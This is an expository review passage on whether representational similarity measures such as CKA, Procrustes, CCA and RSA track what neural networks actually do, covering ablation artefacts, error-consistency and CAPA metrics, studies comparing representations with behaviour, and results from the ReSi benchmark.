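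In *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024) ablated groups of units and checked how well each similarity measure captured the resulting changes in the network's performance and in what a linear decoder could recover. Every measure they tested was more sensitive to decodability than to performance. On average, Procrustes and CKA did better than regularised versions of CCA, which give less weight to directions of small variance than plain CCA does. The advantage of Procrustes and CKA was smaller for performance than for decodability.

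Ding and colleagues found hints of the same gap in their benchmarks, but they used different sets of networks for probes and for whole-network accuracy. Hayne, Jung and Carter compared both targets under ablation, so their result is more direct evidence that a measure can do well on probes but less well on what the network does.

### Similarity as agreement between decoders

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect this result. It shows that CKA, CCA and GULP can all be read as comparisons between linear decoders.

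A decoder tries to predict a target *z*, which has one number for each of the *n* inputs, from a weighted sum of a layer's neurons, *Xw*. The weights are the ones that maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}z^{\top}Xw-\frac{1}{2}w^{\top}G(X)\,w,\qquad G(X)=a\,C_X+b\,I$$

where *C*ₓ = *X*ᵀ*X*/*n* is the covariance matrix of the neurons and *I* is the identity matrix. The first term rewards agreement with the target. The second is a penalty, in which *a* controls the cost of large outputs and *b* the cost of large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives the best weights:

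$$w^*=\frac{1}{n}G(X)^{-1}X^{\top}z$$

The same calculation for the second network gives weights *v*\*. The agreement between the two decoders' outputs is then

$$\langle Xw^*,Yv^*\rangle=z^{\top}K_XK_Y\,z,\qquad K_X=\frac{1}{n}X\,G(X)^{-1}X^{\top}$$

Each *K* is a table with a row and a column for every input, like the tables that CKA compares. So far the result depends on one target. To remove that dependence, Harvey and colleagues average over random targets whose values have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated between inputs, so the expected value of *zz*ᵀ is the identity matrix. The average agreement becomes

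$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle Xw^*,Yv^*\rangle=\mathrm{Tr}(K_XK_Y)$$

The last step is to divide by the square root of the product of the two networks' average agreements with themselves, so that the highest possible score is 1. If *a* is 0, *K*ₓ is *XX*ᵀ times a constant, and the score equals linear CKA. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the score is the average squared canonical correlation, at least for layers of equal width with no zero-variance directions. GULP sets *a* to 1 and uses *b* as its adjustable penalty but reports the average squared difference between the decoders' outputs instead of their agreement.

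A direction with variance λ has a strength of λ/(*a*λ + *b*) in *K*ₓ, so the penalty explains why CKA and CCA weight directions differently. Under GULP, the strength rises with λ but levels off at 1. CKA corresponds to decoders that are restricted to small weights and so rely mostly on the directions that vary most.

This calculation doesn't use the weights that the network applies to the layer. The average also treats every labelling of the inputs as equally important, including random labellings that no network would need. With 1,000 photographs in ten classes, a centred target can vary in 999 independent directions. The class labels span only nine of these, and the average counts each of the other 990 just as much.

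In the two-neuron example, the next layer reads the first neuron's activity. When that activity is the target, the decoders for the intact and damaged layers agree perfectly after the loss of the second neuron and not at all after the loss of the first. Averaging over all targets hides this difference and gives a CKA of 0.71 in both cases.

Procrustes is not an average of this kind, but it is closely tied to one. Suppose both representations are rescaled by the chosen penalty so that each *K* has a trace of 1, and let *P* be the Procrustes distance between them. Harvey and colleagues prove that

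$$\frac{P^4}{R}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Xw^*-Yv^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{4P^2-P^4}{R}$$

where *R* is the effective dimension of the difference between the two tables, calculated from the absolute values of its eigenvalues. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that decoders give similar outputs on average. The reverse holds only if *R* is small. For *P* = 1, the average squared difference between the decoders lies between 0.5 and 1.5 when *R* is 2, but between 0.01 and 0.03 when *R* is 100. Procrustes can therefore register a difference spread thinly over many directions that the average decoder would hardly notice. It still has no information about which of those directions the network uses.

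The theory doesn't predict how large the gap between decodability and performance should be. If a network relied on its directions in proportion to their variance, CKA might track both decodability and performance quite well. The theory also concerns linear regression, whereas probes are usually classifiers. It does show that nothing in how these measures are defined favors information the network uses over other decodable information.

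### Choosing what to decode

A researcher can compute the highest and lowest agreement between two layers instead of averaging over every possible target. Over all targets of unit length, these are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(*K*ₓ*K*ᵧ + *K*ᵧ*K*ₓ). A researcher can also average over only the targets that matter for the question at hand.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2025), in *Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics Through Linear Decoding*, used brain recordings as decoding targets. Each target was the response at one recorded location in one person's V4, a visual area of the cortex, to 1,000 photographs. They compared 56 trained and untrained networks, along with recordings from other people. The trained networks formed much the same clusters as they did under CKA, so the choice of targets made little difference here. But a whole visual area is a broad set of targets,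 and a narrow set, such as a classifier's ten outputs, could give a different result.

Even taking the targets from the network's own outputs would not guarantee that a measure tracks what the network uses. A layer may hold the same information in two places, and a decoder can read the copy that the network does not use.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, found that similarity scores can also miss differences in how computation is divided among neurons. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits and used an extra term in the training objective to change how the neurons grouped by their responses. RSA, CKA and a Procrustes-based score showed no statistically significant change. Yet the two sets of networks differed in their attribution patterns (estimates of what contributes to an output), in how their weights connected similar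 neurons, and in how well they handled unfamiliar inputs. Measures that ignore rotation will miss some differences of this kind, because a rotation can replace specialised neurons with mixtures of them without changing the score.

### Does ablation show what a network uses?

Ablation seems to be a more direct test of use than probing, but it can put a network into a state that no ordinary input produces. The network may then fail because the state is strange, even if the ablated unit carried very little information.

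Suppose a neuron's activity always lies between 9 and 11. Setting it to zero removes a variation of about 1 in either direction, but it also shifts the next layer's input by about 10 times the neuron's weight. CKA, CCA and Procrustes are unaffected by this shift because they subtract each neuron's mean before comparing representations. A linear probe retrained after the ablation can compensate by adjusting its intercept. Zeroing such a neuron could therefore ruin the network's performance while similarity and decodability hardly change, which would make the measures look worse at tracking what the network uses than they are.

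This may have affected the 2022 experiments by Hayne and colleagues, in which zeroing the most active selective units did the most damage. Zeroing also changes those units' outputs the most. The concern is smaller in networks like AlexNet and VGG16, where a unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so zero is an ordinary value for any one unit. But zeroing a sixteenth of a layer at once may still produce a very unusual pattern of activity.

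Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of ablation, which they call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the current input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives a combination of signals it has never met. Their remedy is to replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

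$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big)$$

Here *M*(*X*) is the intact network's output, *M*_A(*X*, *a*) is its output with component *A* fixed at *a*, and the loss 𝓛 measures the difference between them. A constant contains no information about the current input, so deletion is already complete, and any extra damage from replacing the component with zero, its mean or its value on a random other input must come from spoofing.

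They compared these methods on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They used counterfactual ablation as the reference. It replaces a component's value with the one computed from the same sentence with different names, and so disturbs little else.

| Replacement value | Damage from the best constant as a share of damage from this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
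|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value from a random other input | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing accounted for almost 90% of the damage from zeroing. The rank correlations matter more for testing similarity measures, since these tests check whether larger changes in similarity go with larger changes in performance. If zeroing ranks components differently by importance than a gentler ablation does, it can change which measure appears to track performance best. These numbers come from one language model and one task, so they don't show how large the effect would be in an image classifier. Li and Janson also accept that the best constant may still mislead the network a little.

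Mean ablation is a simpler improvement. For the neuron that stays between 9 and 11, it removes the variation and keeps the constant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that when a language model was cut down to the parts needed for one task, it had to keep more components to perform well if zero ablation was used. This was probably because zeroing irrelevant components disturbed relevant ones later in the network.

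An intervention can give each unit a realistic value and still produce an unrealistic overall state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a layer with two neurons whose natural states fill a disc of radius *r*. Combining the first neuron's value from one natural state with the second's from another can produce a state as far as √2 *r* from the centre, outside the disc. The paper proves that such mixing will eventually leave the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the neurons' axes. It also reports that three common intervention methods moved the activations of real networks away from their natural distribution.

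Leaving the natural region does not always invalidate an experiment. If the next layer's weights cancel a change completely, the change can't affect anything later. In the two-neuron example at the start, we could give the second neuron any value. But an unnatural state may activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate, and that pathway may even produce the output the researcher expected. Grant and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a term to one intervention method's training objective to keep altered states close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this made the altered states more natural without lowering the method's accuracy. Plain ablation has no such training step, but a researcher can still measure how far the ablated activations are from natural ones and be more cautious about the furthest cases.

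Ablation can also understate a unit's role. If two units carry the same signal and either is enough for the next layer, removing one has no effect, even though the network was using both. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) removed random sets of 10% to 50% of the units in single layers of three networks. Accuracy changed only slightly at the lower percentages, so the study's main results come from removing half a layer. Ablating units in groups, as both studies by Hayne and colleagues did, helps only if the units that can replace each other are in the same group.

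## Does a measure predict whether two networks make the same predictions and errors?

Two networks with the same accuracy can fail on different inputs, so matching accuracies are weak evidence that they work alike. A stricter check compares their answers one input at a time. This check needs only the outputs, so unlike ablation, it doesn't risk pushing a network into an unnatural state.

### Measuring agreement

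Ding and colleagues used the difference in accuracy, a crude measure of how differently two networks behave. The share of inputs on which the networks give different answers is a finer measure. The ReSi benchmark tests similarity measures against both kinds of difference.

Both of these treat an answer as all or nothing. Most classifiers and language models give every possible answer a probability, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence compares these probabilities directly. If *p* and *q* are the two networks' probabilities for one input and *m* is their average, then

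$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if no answer gets a nonzero probability from both networks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples in which the divergence is smaller when the networks' top answers differ than when they match. If one network gives two answers probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ but the divergence is only 0.0003. If the probabilities are 99% and 1% in one network and 51% and 49% in the other, the top answers match but the divergence is 0.27.

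None of these measures allows for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two unrelated networks that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of inputs and both wrong on 1%, so they will be right or wrong together 82% of the time. Error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced for comparing image classifiers with people, subtracts this expected agreement. With accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, and *c* for the observed share of inputs on which the networks are right or wrong together, it is

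$$\kappa=\frac{c-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

This is Cohen's kappa, calculated from whether each answer is right. The same overlap can give very different values of κ:

| Accuracy of both networks | Right or wrong together | Expected by chance | κ | Share of each network's errors that the other also makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 0.44 | 50% |
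| 60% | 90% | 52% | 0.79 | 87.5% |

In both rows, exactly one network is right on 10% of inputs, so each network is wrong alone on 5%. The 90%-accurate networks each err on 10% of inputs, so they share half of their errors. The 60%-accurate networks each err on 40% of inputs, so they share seven-eighths of their errors.

When the two accuracies are equal, κ can also be interpreted as a probability of copying, as Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If the second network copies the first network's response with some fixed probability and otherwise responds independently with the same accuracy, κ equals that probability. For example, we would see a κ of 0.44 if the second network copied 44% of its responses.

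Unequal accuracies limit how high κ can be. If one network is 90% accurate and the other 60%, they can be right or wrong together on at most 70% of inputs, and κ can't exceed 0.29, even if the worse network fails on every input the better one fails on. If only one network is perfect, κ is 0. A low κ between networks of different accuracy may therefore reflect only the gap in accuracy, rather than a difference in which inputs are difficult for them.

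### Which wrong answer did they give?

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they are different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues correct this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), designed for language models answering multiple-choice questions. It has the same form as κ but uses the networks' probabilities. For *n* questions with *m* options each,

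$$c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_x\sum_o p_1(o\mid x)\,p_2(o\mid x),\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

where *p*₁(*o* | *x*) is the probability that the first model gives option *o* on question *x*, and *p̄*₁ is its average probability for the correct option. The first quantity is how often the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

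Suppose the two 60%-accurate networks in the table answer four-option questions and put all their probability on one option each time. They are both wrong on 35% of questions. If they always choose the same wrong option on those questions, CAPA is 0.83, and if they always choose different ones, it is 0.23. Error consistency is 0.79 in both cases.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, however, only confident models can score close to 1. Suppose a model gives the correct option 70% and each of the other three 10% on every question. Its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is 0, because *c* and *c*ₑₓₚ are both 0.52. The copies agree no more than their average probabilities imply, since those probabilities are the same on every question. A CAPA of 0.3 might therefore mean moderate overlap between confident models or near-perfect agreement between hesitant ones.

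### Images that every network gets right or wrong

A high κ may also reflect the inputs more than the networks. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, trained variants of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They usually changed one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the learning rate, the starting weights or the order of the training data. Error consistency with the original network was about 0.7 whatever they changed. Changing the architecture mattered about as little as allowing small random variations in the hardware's arithmetic.

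They then compared 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer, a recurrent network and a model trained on images with captions. At least ten of the models were right on 46.0% of the test images, labelled "trivial", and at least ten were wrong on another 11.5%, labelled "impossible". Only the remaining 42.5% could reveal much about how the models differ. The difficulty seems to come largely from the images, since people shown a trivial and an impossible image could pick the one that was easier for networks 81% of the time.

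With these shares, image difficulty alone could give two networks a κ of 0.52. This would happen if both were right on every trivial image, both were wrong on every impossible one, and each was independently right half the time on the rest.

When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, κ fell sharply and for many pairs came close to zero. This probably overstates how independent the models are, because the same models determined which images to remove. With only two models, the procedure would remove every image that both got right or both got wrong. With 11 models, the effect is much weaker but still present. Choosing the images with a separate group of models would avoid the problem.

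If κ is about 0.7 for every pair of networks, a similarity measure has little variation to predict. Even if κ does vary, a measure may predict it well by reflecting which images are difficult for both networks, without capturing anything about how either network handles them.

### How many inputs are enough?

κ is also noisy because it depends on individual answers. Klein and colleagues estimate the noise by randomly resampling the inputs with replacement many times and recalculating κ each time. The middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval. In simulations with a true κ of 0.5, this interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs.

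Klein and colleagues applied the method to a well-known comparison of 52 vision models with human observers on distorted photographs. People were still more consistent with one another than models were with people, but every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The average rank correlation between the original ranking and the resampled ones was 0.88 (Kendall's τ), so a typical resample kept about 94% of pairs of models in the same order. On Brain-Score, any of the top ten models could have been second best. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 inputs per classifier, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%.

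Noise of this size also limits how strongly any similarity measure can correlate with the observed values of κ. An interval 0.2 wide corresponds to a standard error of about 0.05. If the true values of κ also have a standard deviation of 0.05 across pairs of networks, even a perfect measure would correlate with the observed values at only about 0.71. A modest correlation may therefore be due to noisy estimates of κ rather than a flaw in the measure.

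### Do similarity scores follow behaviour?

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) carried out the most direct test on vision models in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They compared 19 models on 20 sets of images. The paper's overview mentions nine similarity measures and ten behavioural metrics, but the paper defines only eight measures and nine metrics. Seventeen of the image sets contained altered photographs or drawings of familiar objects, such as silhouettes, sketches and images with added noise. The other three tested recognition of textures, flowers and faces.

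For each image set, they trained a linear classifier on each network's activations, usually from the layer just before the output, and recorded its answers on images that it had not trained on. The behavioural metrics then compared these answers for every pair of networks. Some metrics used only whether each answer was right, as κ does, while others compared output probabilities or the kinds of mistake, such as how often a classifier took a cat for a dog. Finally, Bo and colleagues averaged the behavioural metrics and correlated the result with each measure's scores across pairs of networks:

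| Measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression (linear predictivity) | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

The behavioural metrics also agreed with one another (average correlation 0.85) more than the similarity measures did (0.58). Some of that agreement comes from how the metrics are defined. For example, one metric counts the inputs on which exactly one network is right, and another rescales that count.

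Bo and colleagues conclude that Procrustes and CKA are better guides to behaviour than linear regression, which is widely used in neuroscience. They suggest that regression is too flexible, since trained networks can predict the activations of untrained ones with high scores. A theoretical argument still supports regression-based measures, but it doesn't depend on how well they match behaviour in a test like this.

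The correlations are harder to interpret because some of the networks were untrained. The paper's model lists suggest that 13 of the 19 entries were trained and six were not, which would mean that 78 of the 171 pairs combine a trained network with an untrained one. These pairs behave differently from pairs of trained networks, so a measure can have a high correlation just by giving them low scores.

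A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Bo and colleagues report how well each measure separates the 78 trained–untrained pairs from the 78 pairs of trained networks, using *d*′, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by their typical spread. For two groups of equal size, the correlation between a score and group membership is

$$r=\frac{d'}{\sqrt{d'^2+4}}$$

Procrustes has a *d*′ of 3.73, which implies a correlation of 0.88 with group membership. The behavioural metric that separates the groups least well has a *d*′ of 1.68, which implies a correlation of 0.64. If this separation were all they shared, the two would still correlate at 0.88 × 0.64, or about 0.57. The same calculation gives 0.18 for CCA and 0.17 for linear regression. These figures ignore pairs of untrained networks, and the averaged behavioural metrics may separate the groups better than the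 weakest one does. Even so, training alone could explain much of the gap between Procrustes and the two weakest measures.

The study is therefore good evidence that Procrustes and CKA distinguish networks that have learned something from networks that haven't. It is much weaker evidence that, among trained networks, the pairs with the most similar representations make the most similar mistakes. Repeating the correlations with only trained networks would be a simple test of this. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on coarse differences and did not test finer ones, such as changes in the starting weights.

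Several of the image sets are also small. The edge and silhouette sets have 160 images each. Even if all 160 were available for testing, the interval around a κ of 0.5 would be about 0.3 wide at 75% accuracy. Averaging over many metrics and image sets reduces this noise but can't remove the effect of including untrained networks.

### Choosing a decoder

The answers in this test came from newly trained classifiers, not from the networks' own output layers. The test therefore partly measures what a linear decoder can extract, which Procrustes and CKA already tracked better than they tracked performance under ablation. A different decoder could also change the result. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, argue that the choice of decoder affects error consistency because error consistency depends on accuracy,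 and some decoders are more accurate than others.

Their alternative compares where two networks place each image between two classes, such as cats and dogs. It reduces each network's activations to the same number of dimensions, then finds the axis that best separates the classes in each network. The score is the correlation between the images' positions on the two axes, calculated separately within each class and averaged over all pairs of classes. It is high if the cats closest to the dogs on one network's axis are also closest to the dogs on the other's, even if both networks classify every cat correctly.

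This avoids the problem that accurate networks make few errors to compare. It also ignores directions that don't help separate the classes, which CKA and Procrustes include. Qian and colleagues used it mainly to compare 43 image classifiers with recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys scored about 0.57 with each other, while the average score between models and monkeys was 0.29. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy were less like the monkeys, which is evidence against the idea that better classifiers make more brain-like decisions. But the researcher still has to fit the axis, and the network may use a different one.

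### Agreement on familiar inputs and on new ones

If two networks are each 99% accurate on a set of inputs that each have one right answer, they must give the same answer on at least 98% of them, however differently they work. Training pushes networks towards this agreement on inputs like those in the training data. Nothing comparable constrains their answers to other inputs, which is why the BERT models could perform similarly on ordinary sentences but very differently on the HANS benchmark.

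Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) examined the effect on similarity scores in *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They tested the networks on unfamiliar arrangements of brackets and on nesting deeper than any in training.

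A two-layer transformer can solve this task by counting the nesting depth in its first layer and using that depth in its second layer to find the matching bracket. The trained networks appeared to work in roughly this way. Friedman and colleagues therefore compared the second layer's keys and queries, the vectors that determine which earlier positions the network attends to. These vectors were a sensible choice for predicting the network's answers.

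They trained three networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 dimensions, and compared networks of the same width. As width increased, the networks' keys and queries became more similar by CKA, but the networks made the same prediction on a smaller share of unfamiliar inputs.

The experiment shows that the two trends diverge across widths, but with only three networks at each width, it provides little evidence about whether the pair with the highest CKA at a given width also agrees most. The share of identical predictions is also not corrected for accuracy. The widest networks became less accurate on deep nesting late in training, and less accurate networks have more opportunities to disagree. Even so, these networks did disagree, and CKA did not detect it.

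The choice of component made a large difference. Friedman and colleagues found that, on deeply nested strings, CKA followed prediction agreement during training most closely when computed from the output of the second layer's feedforward part, which processes each position after attention. This suggests that the networks' differences arose in the feedforward part and not in the keys and queries. PWCCA and Procrustes also gave different results from CKA on the keys and queries. A researcher who didn't already know the networks' predictions would have had no obvious way to choose between the components or the measures.

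A very small change in representation can matter only on new inputs. In a second study by the same group, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues simplified the second layer's keys and queries in similar bracket-matching networks. They found the main directions of these vectors on 1,000 training strings, kept as few as four of the 32 directions, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The simplified network's predictions matched the original's almost exactly on familiar arrangements of brackets, but often differed on unfamiliar ones, where the original was still almost perfect.

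The discarded directions had little variance on the training strings, so removing them would hardly affect CKA there, but they evidently mattered more on the new strings. Another simplification forced the second layer to attend to only one earlier position. It had the opposite effect on deeper nesting, making the network slightly more accurate than the original. Both kinds of simplified network matched the original well on familiar strings.

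The same study found similar gaps in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code and then tested on other programming languages. The gaps varied with the kind of prediction and were probably largest where the network has to use one feature precisely.

Unfamiliar inputs don't necessarily expose such differences. Meding and colleagues quote error consistencies of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.67 between convolutional networks on three sets of unusual images, not much lower than the 0.7 they found on ordinary photographs. Different ways of solving the task have to give different answers on the inputs. Clear photographs with incorrect marks would separate the network that recognises animals from the one that reads a mark in the corner, but blurred photographs with correct marks would be a poor test.

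### Large language models

Language models seem to be making increasingly similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two demanding sets of multiple-choice questions. They used CAPA to compare each model with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models had more similar errors, and harder questions explained little of the rise. More capable models may also be more confident, which would raise CAPA. Confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other agreement metrics showed the same trend, though less clearly.

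This resembles the claim that representations converge as models improve. But similarity of representations and similarity of errors could both rise with capability without being otherwise related. Showing that similar representations go with similar errors would require comparing pairs of models at the same level of capability and finding that pairs with higher similarity scores share more mistakes.

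Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the representations and answers of 14 language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For each pair of models, they computed CKA separately on the questions the two models answered alike and those they answered differently. CKA was higher when the answers differed (0.951) than when they matched (0.906). It was highest when both models were wrong (0.959) and lowest when both were right (0.897).

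Question difficulty showed the same pattern. CKA was 0.897 on questions that at most four of the 14 models answered correctly and 0.830 on questions that at least ten did. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 for hard questions and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that models that succeed at arithmetic have to work alike because there are few correct ways to do it, but they offer this explanation after the fact.

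These results show that models can have a high CKA on a set of questions without agreeing on the answers. They don't show that more similar models agree less, because they compare sets of questions, not pairs of models. CKA also depends on which questions are in the set. For example, a set that mixes arithmetic problems with questions about popular misconceptions could score high because every model represents the two kinds differently. Uncorrected CKA also rises when there are fewer inputs. In the same study, randomly initialised models had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so a high score here need not reflect anything the models learned.

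Similarity also depends on the layer. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, a drop that an average over all layers would hide. Models may therefore represent a question similarly and then process it differently.

Similar representations can also produce different answers because an answer can depend on a fine distinction. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models using a version of RSA that can restrict the comparison to sentences that are close together in at least one of two models. On ordinary web text, the correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 within the smallest neighbourhoods.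 Part of this drop is statistical, because restricting the range of distances tends to lower a correlation.

Wu and Khosla also changed the sentences in one model's input while keeping most of the words. Changes to logical scope, such as which part of a sentence a "not" applies to, reduced the similarity between models much more than changes to who did what to whom. They didn't compare the models' answers, so it is still untested whether models with different local neighbourhoods also disagree about sentences that differ in these small ways.

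The best evidence that similarity scores predict some behaviour comes from games between models. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) paired 23 language models in every combination and had them play four games that reward cooperation and work together on four creative tasks. In one game, a model gives a one-word hint and its partner has to guess the secret word. The researchers measured each pair's similarity by averaging linear CKA over all combinations of layers, using ordinary text unrelated to the games.

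Pairs with higher CKA cooperated better and produced less novel work. The predicted number of correct guesses in the word game was about 66% higher at the highest CKA than at the lowest. Both relationships remained after the researchers controlled for model size and differences in performance, and they were consistent across four versions of CKA. Two of those versions correct for CKA's bias, so chance similarity from wide layers is an unlikely explanation.

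This is a more demanding test than comparing trained networks with untrained ones, and CKA passed it. The result supports using CKA to predict how well two language models will work together. It doesn't establish that a pair with a high score will fail on the same questions, because cooperation can improve without the models making the same errors. The 276 pairs also include 23 in which a model played with a copy of itself, and others in which the models came from the same family. Such models share training data and vocabulary as well as representations, and a shared vocabulary would help in a guessing game. Similarity in early layers predicted the outcomes best, so Potter and colleagues suggest that shared words and meanings are the main factor.

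## Which measures do best when many are tested side by side?

Ding and colleagues compared three measures and Bo and colleagues compared eight, but they used different networks and different checks, so their results can't be merged into one ranking. ReSi, the benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, tests 24 measures on the same trained networks. These networks cover 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. In one of the graphs, the points are research papers linked by citations, and the network predicts each paper's subject.

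### The six tests

Two tests use predictions as ground truth. For each architecture and dataset, Klabunde and colleagues trained ten networks that differ only in seed, which gives 45 pairs. The accuracy test uses a rank correlation to check whether the pairs that a measure rates as less similar also differ more in accuracy. The output test replaces the difference in accuracy with the share of inputs on which two networks give different answers, or with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their probabilities. Comparing only seeds avoids the main weakness of the study by Bo and colleagues, where the contrast between trained and untrained networks could explain much of the correlation. But changing the seed varies more in some networks than in others. The BERT models start from separately pretrained networks, while the copies of SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, all start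 from the same one.

Three more tests base their ground truth on how the networks were trained. Each uses groups of five networks, and a measure should rate networks in the same group as more alike than networks in different groups.

- In the random-label test, one group learns from correct labels and the others from labels that are partly or wholly random, which a network can only memorise.
- In the shortcut test, the training data contain a planted clue to the label. For images it is a small coloured dot, with one colour per class. For BERT it is an extra token at the start of the sentence. The groups differ in how often the clue is right. The measures then compare the networks on test inputs with random clues.
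- In the augmentation test, the groups differ in how heavily the researchers altered the training examples, by adding noise to images, replacing, swapping or deleting words, or removing links from graphs.

The simplest score for these tests is the conformity rate. Take a network *R*, another network *R*′ from its own group and a third network *R*\* from a different group. The rate is the share of all such triples for which

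$$s(R,R')>s(R,R^*)$$

Guessing gives a conformity rate of about 50%. The main score is the area under the precision–recall curve. To compute it, one sorts all pairs from most to least similar. At each same-group pair, one notes what share of the pairs so far are same-group pairs, then averages these shares. The area is 1 if every same-group pair comes before every other pair. Measures with a conformity rate near 50% typically have an area of about 0.2 with three groups and about 0.33 with two, so these are roughly the levels for guessing.

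The sixth test is based on the order of layers within a single network. Each layer transforms the output of the one before, so similarity should fall as layers get further apart. For any layers *i* ≤ *j* < *k* ≤ *l*, the outer pair (*i*, *l*) should be no more similar than the inner pair (*j*, *k*). Klabunde and colleagues also report the rank correlation between similarity and closeness in depth.

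The other five tests use only the last hidden layer. This choice is well justified, because the network's predictions come directly from that layer and show whether the network learned the shortcut. But it limits what we can conclude about other layers. On the HANS sentences, for example, CKA tracked accuracy much better in the middle of BERT than at the last layer.

### No measure wins everywhere

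The table gives results for five measures on BERT models trained on film reviews and on ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The tests of accuracy difference, output difference and layer order use rank correlation, and the other three use the area just described. Higher scores are better on all six tests.

| Test | Networks | PWCCA | Procrustes | Linear CKA | RSA | Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) |
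|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | BERT | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.23 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy difference | ResNet-18 | −0.02 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Output difference | BERT | −0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Output difference | ResNet-18 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Random labels | BERT | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Random labels | ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
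| Shortcuts | BERT | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Shortcuts | ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | BERT | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Augmentation | ResNet-18 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Layer order | BERT | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Layer order | ResNet-18 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.55 |

PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly but almost fails on ResNet-18. In BERT, neighbour overlap is the best of the five measures at detecting shortcuts but close to the worst at detecting random labels.

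Klabunde and colleagues ranked the measures within every combination of test, dataset and architecture in the benchmark, then combined the ranks for each domain. Linear CKA came first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The Jaccard version of neighbour overlap, which few earlier comparisons had included, came first for vision, and measures based on neighbours also did well on graphs. Procrustes was in the top half in all three domains. RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

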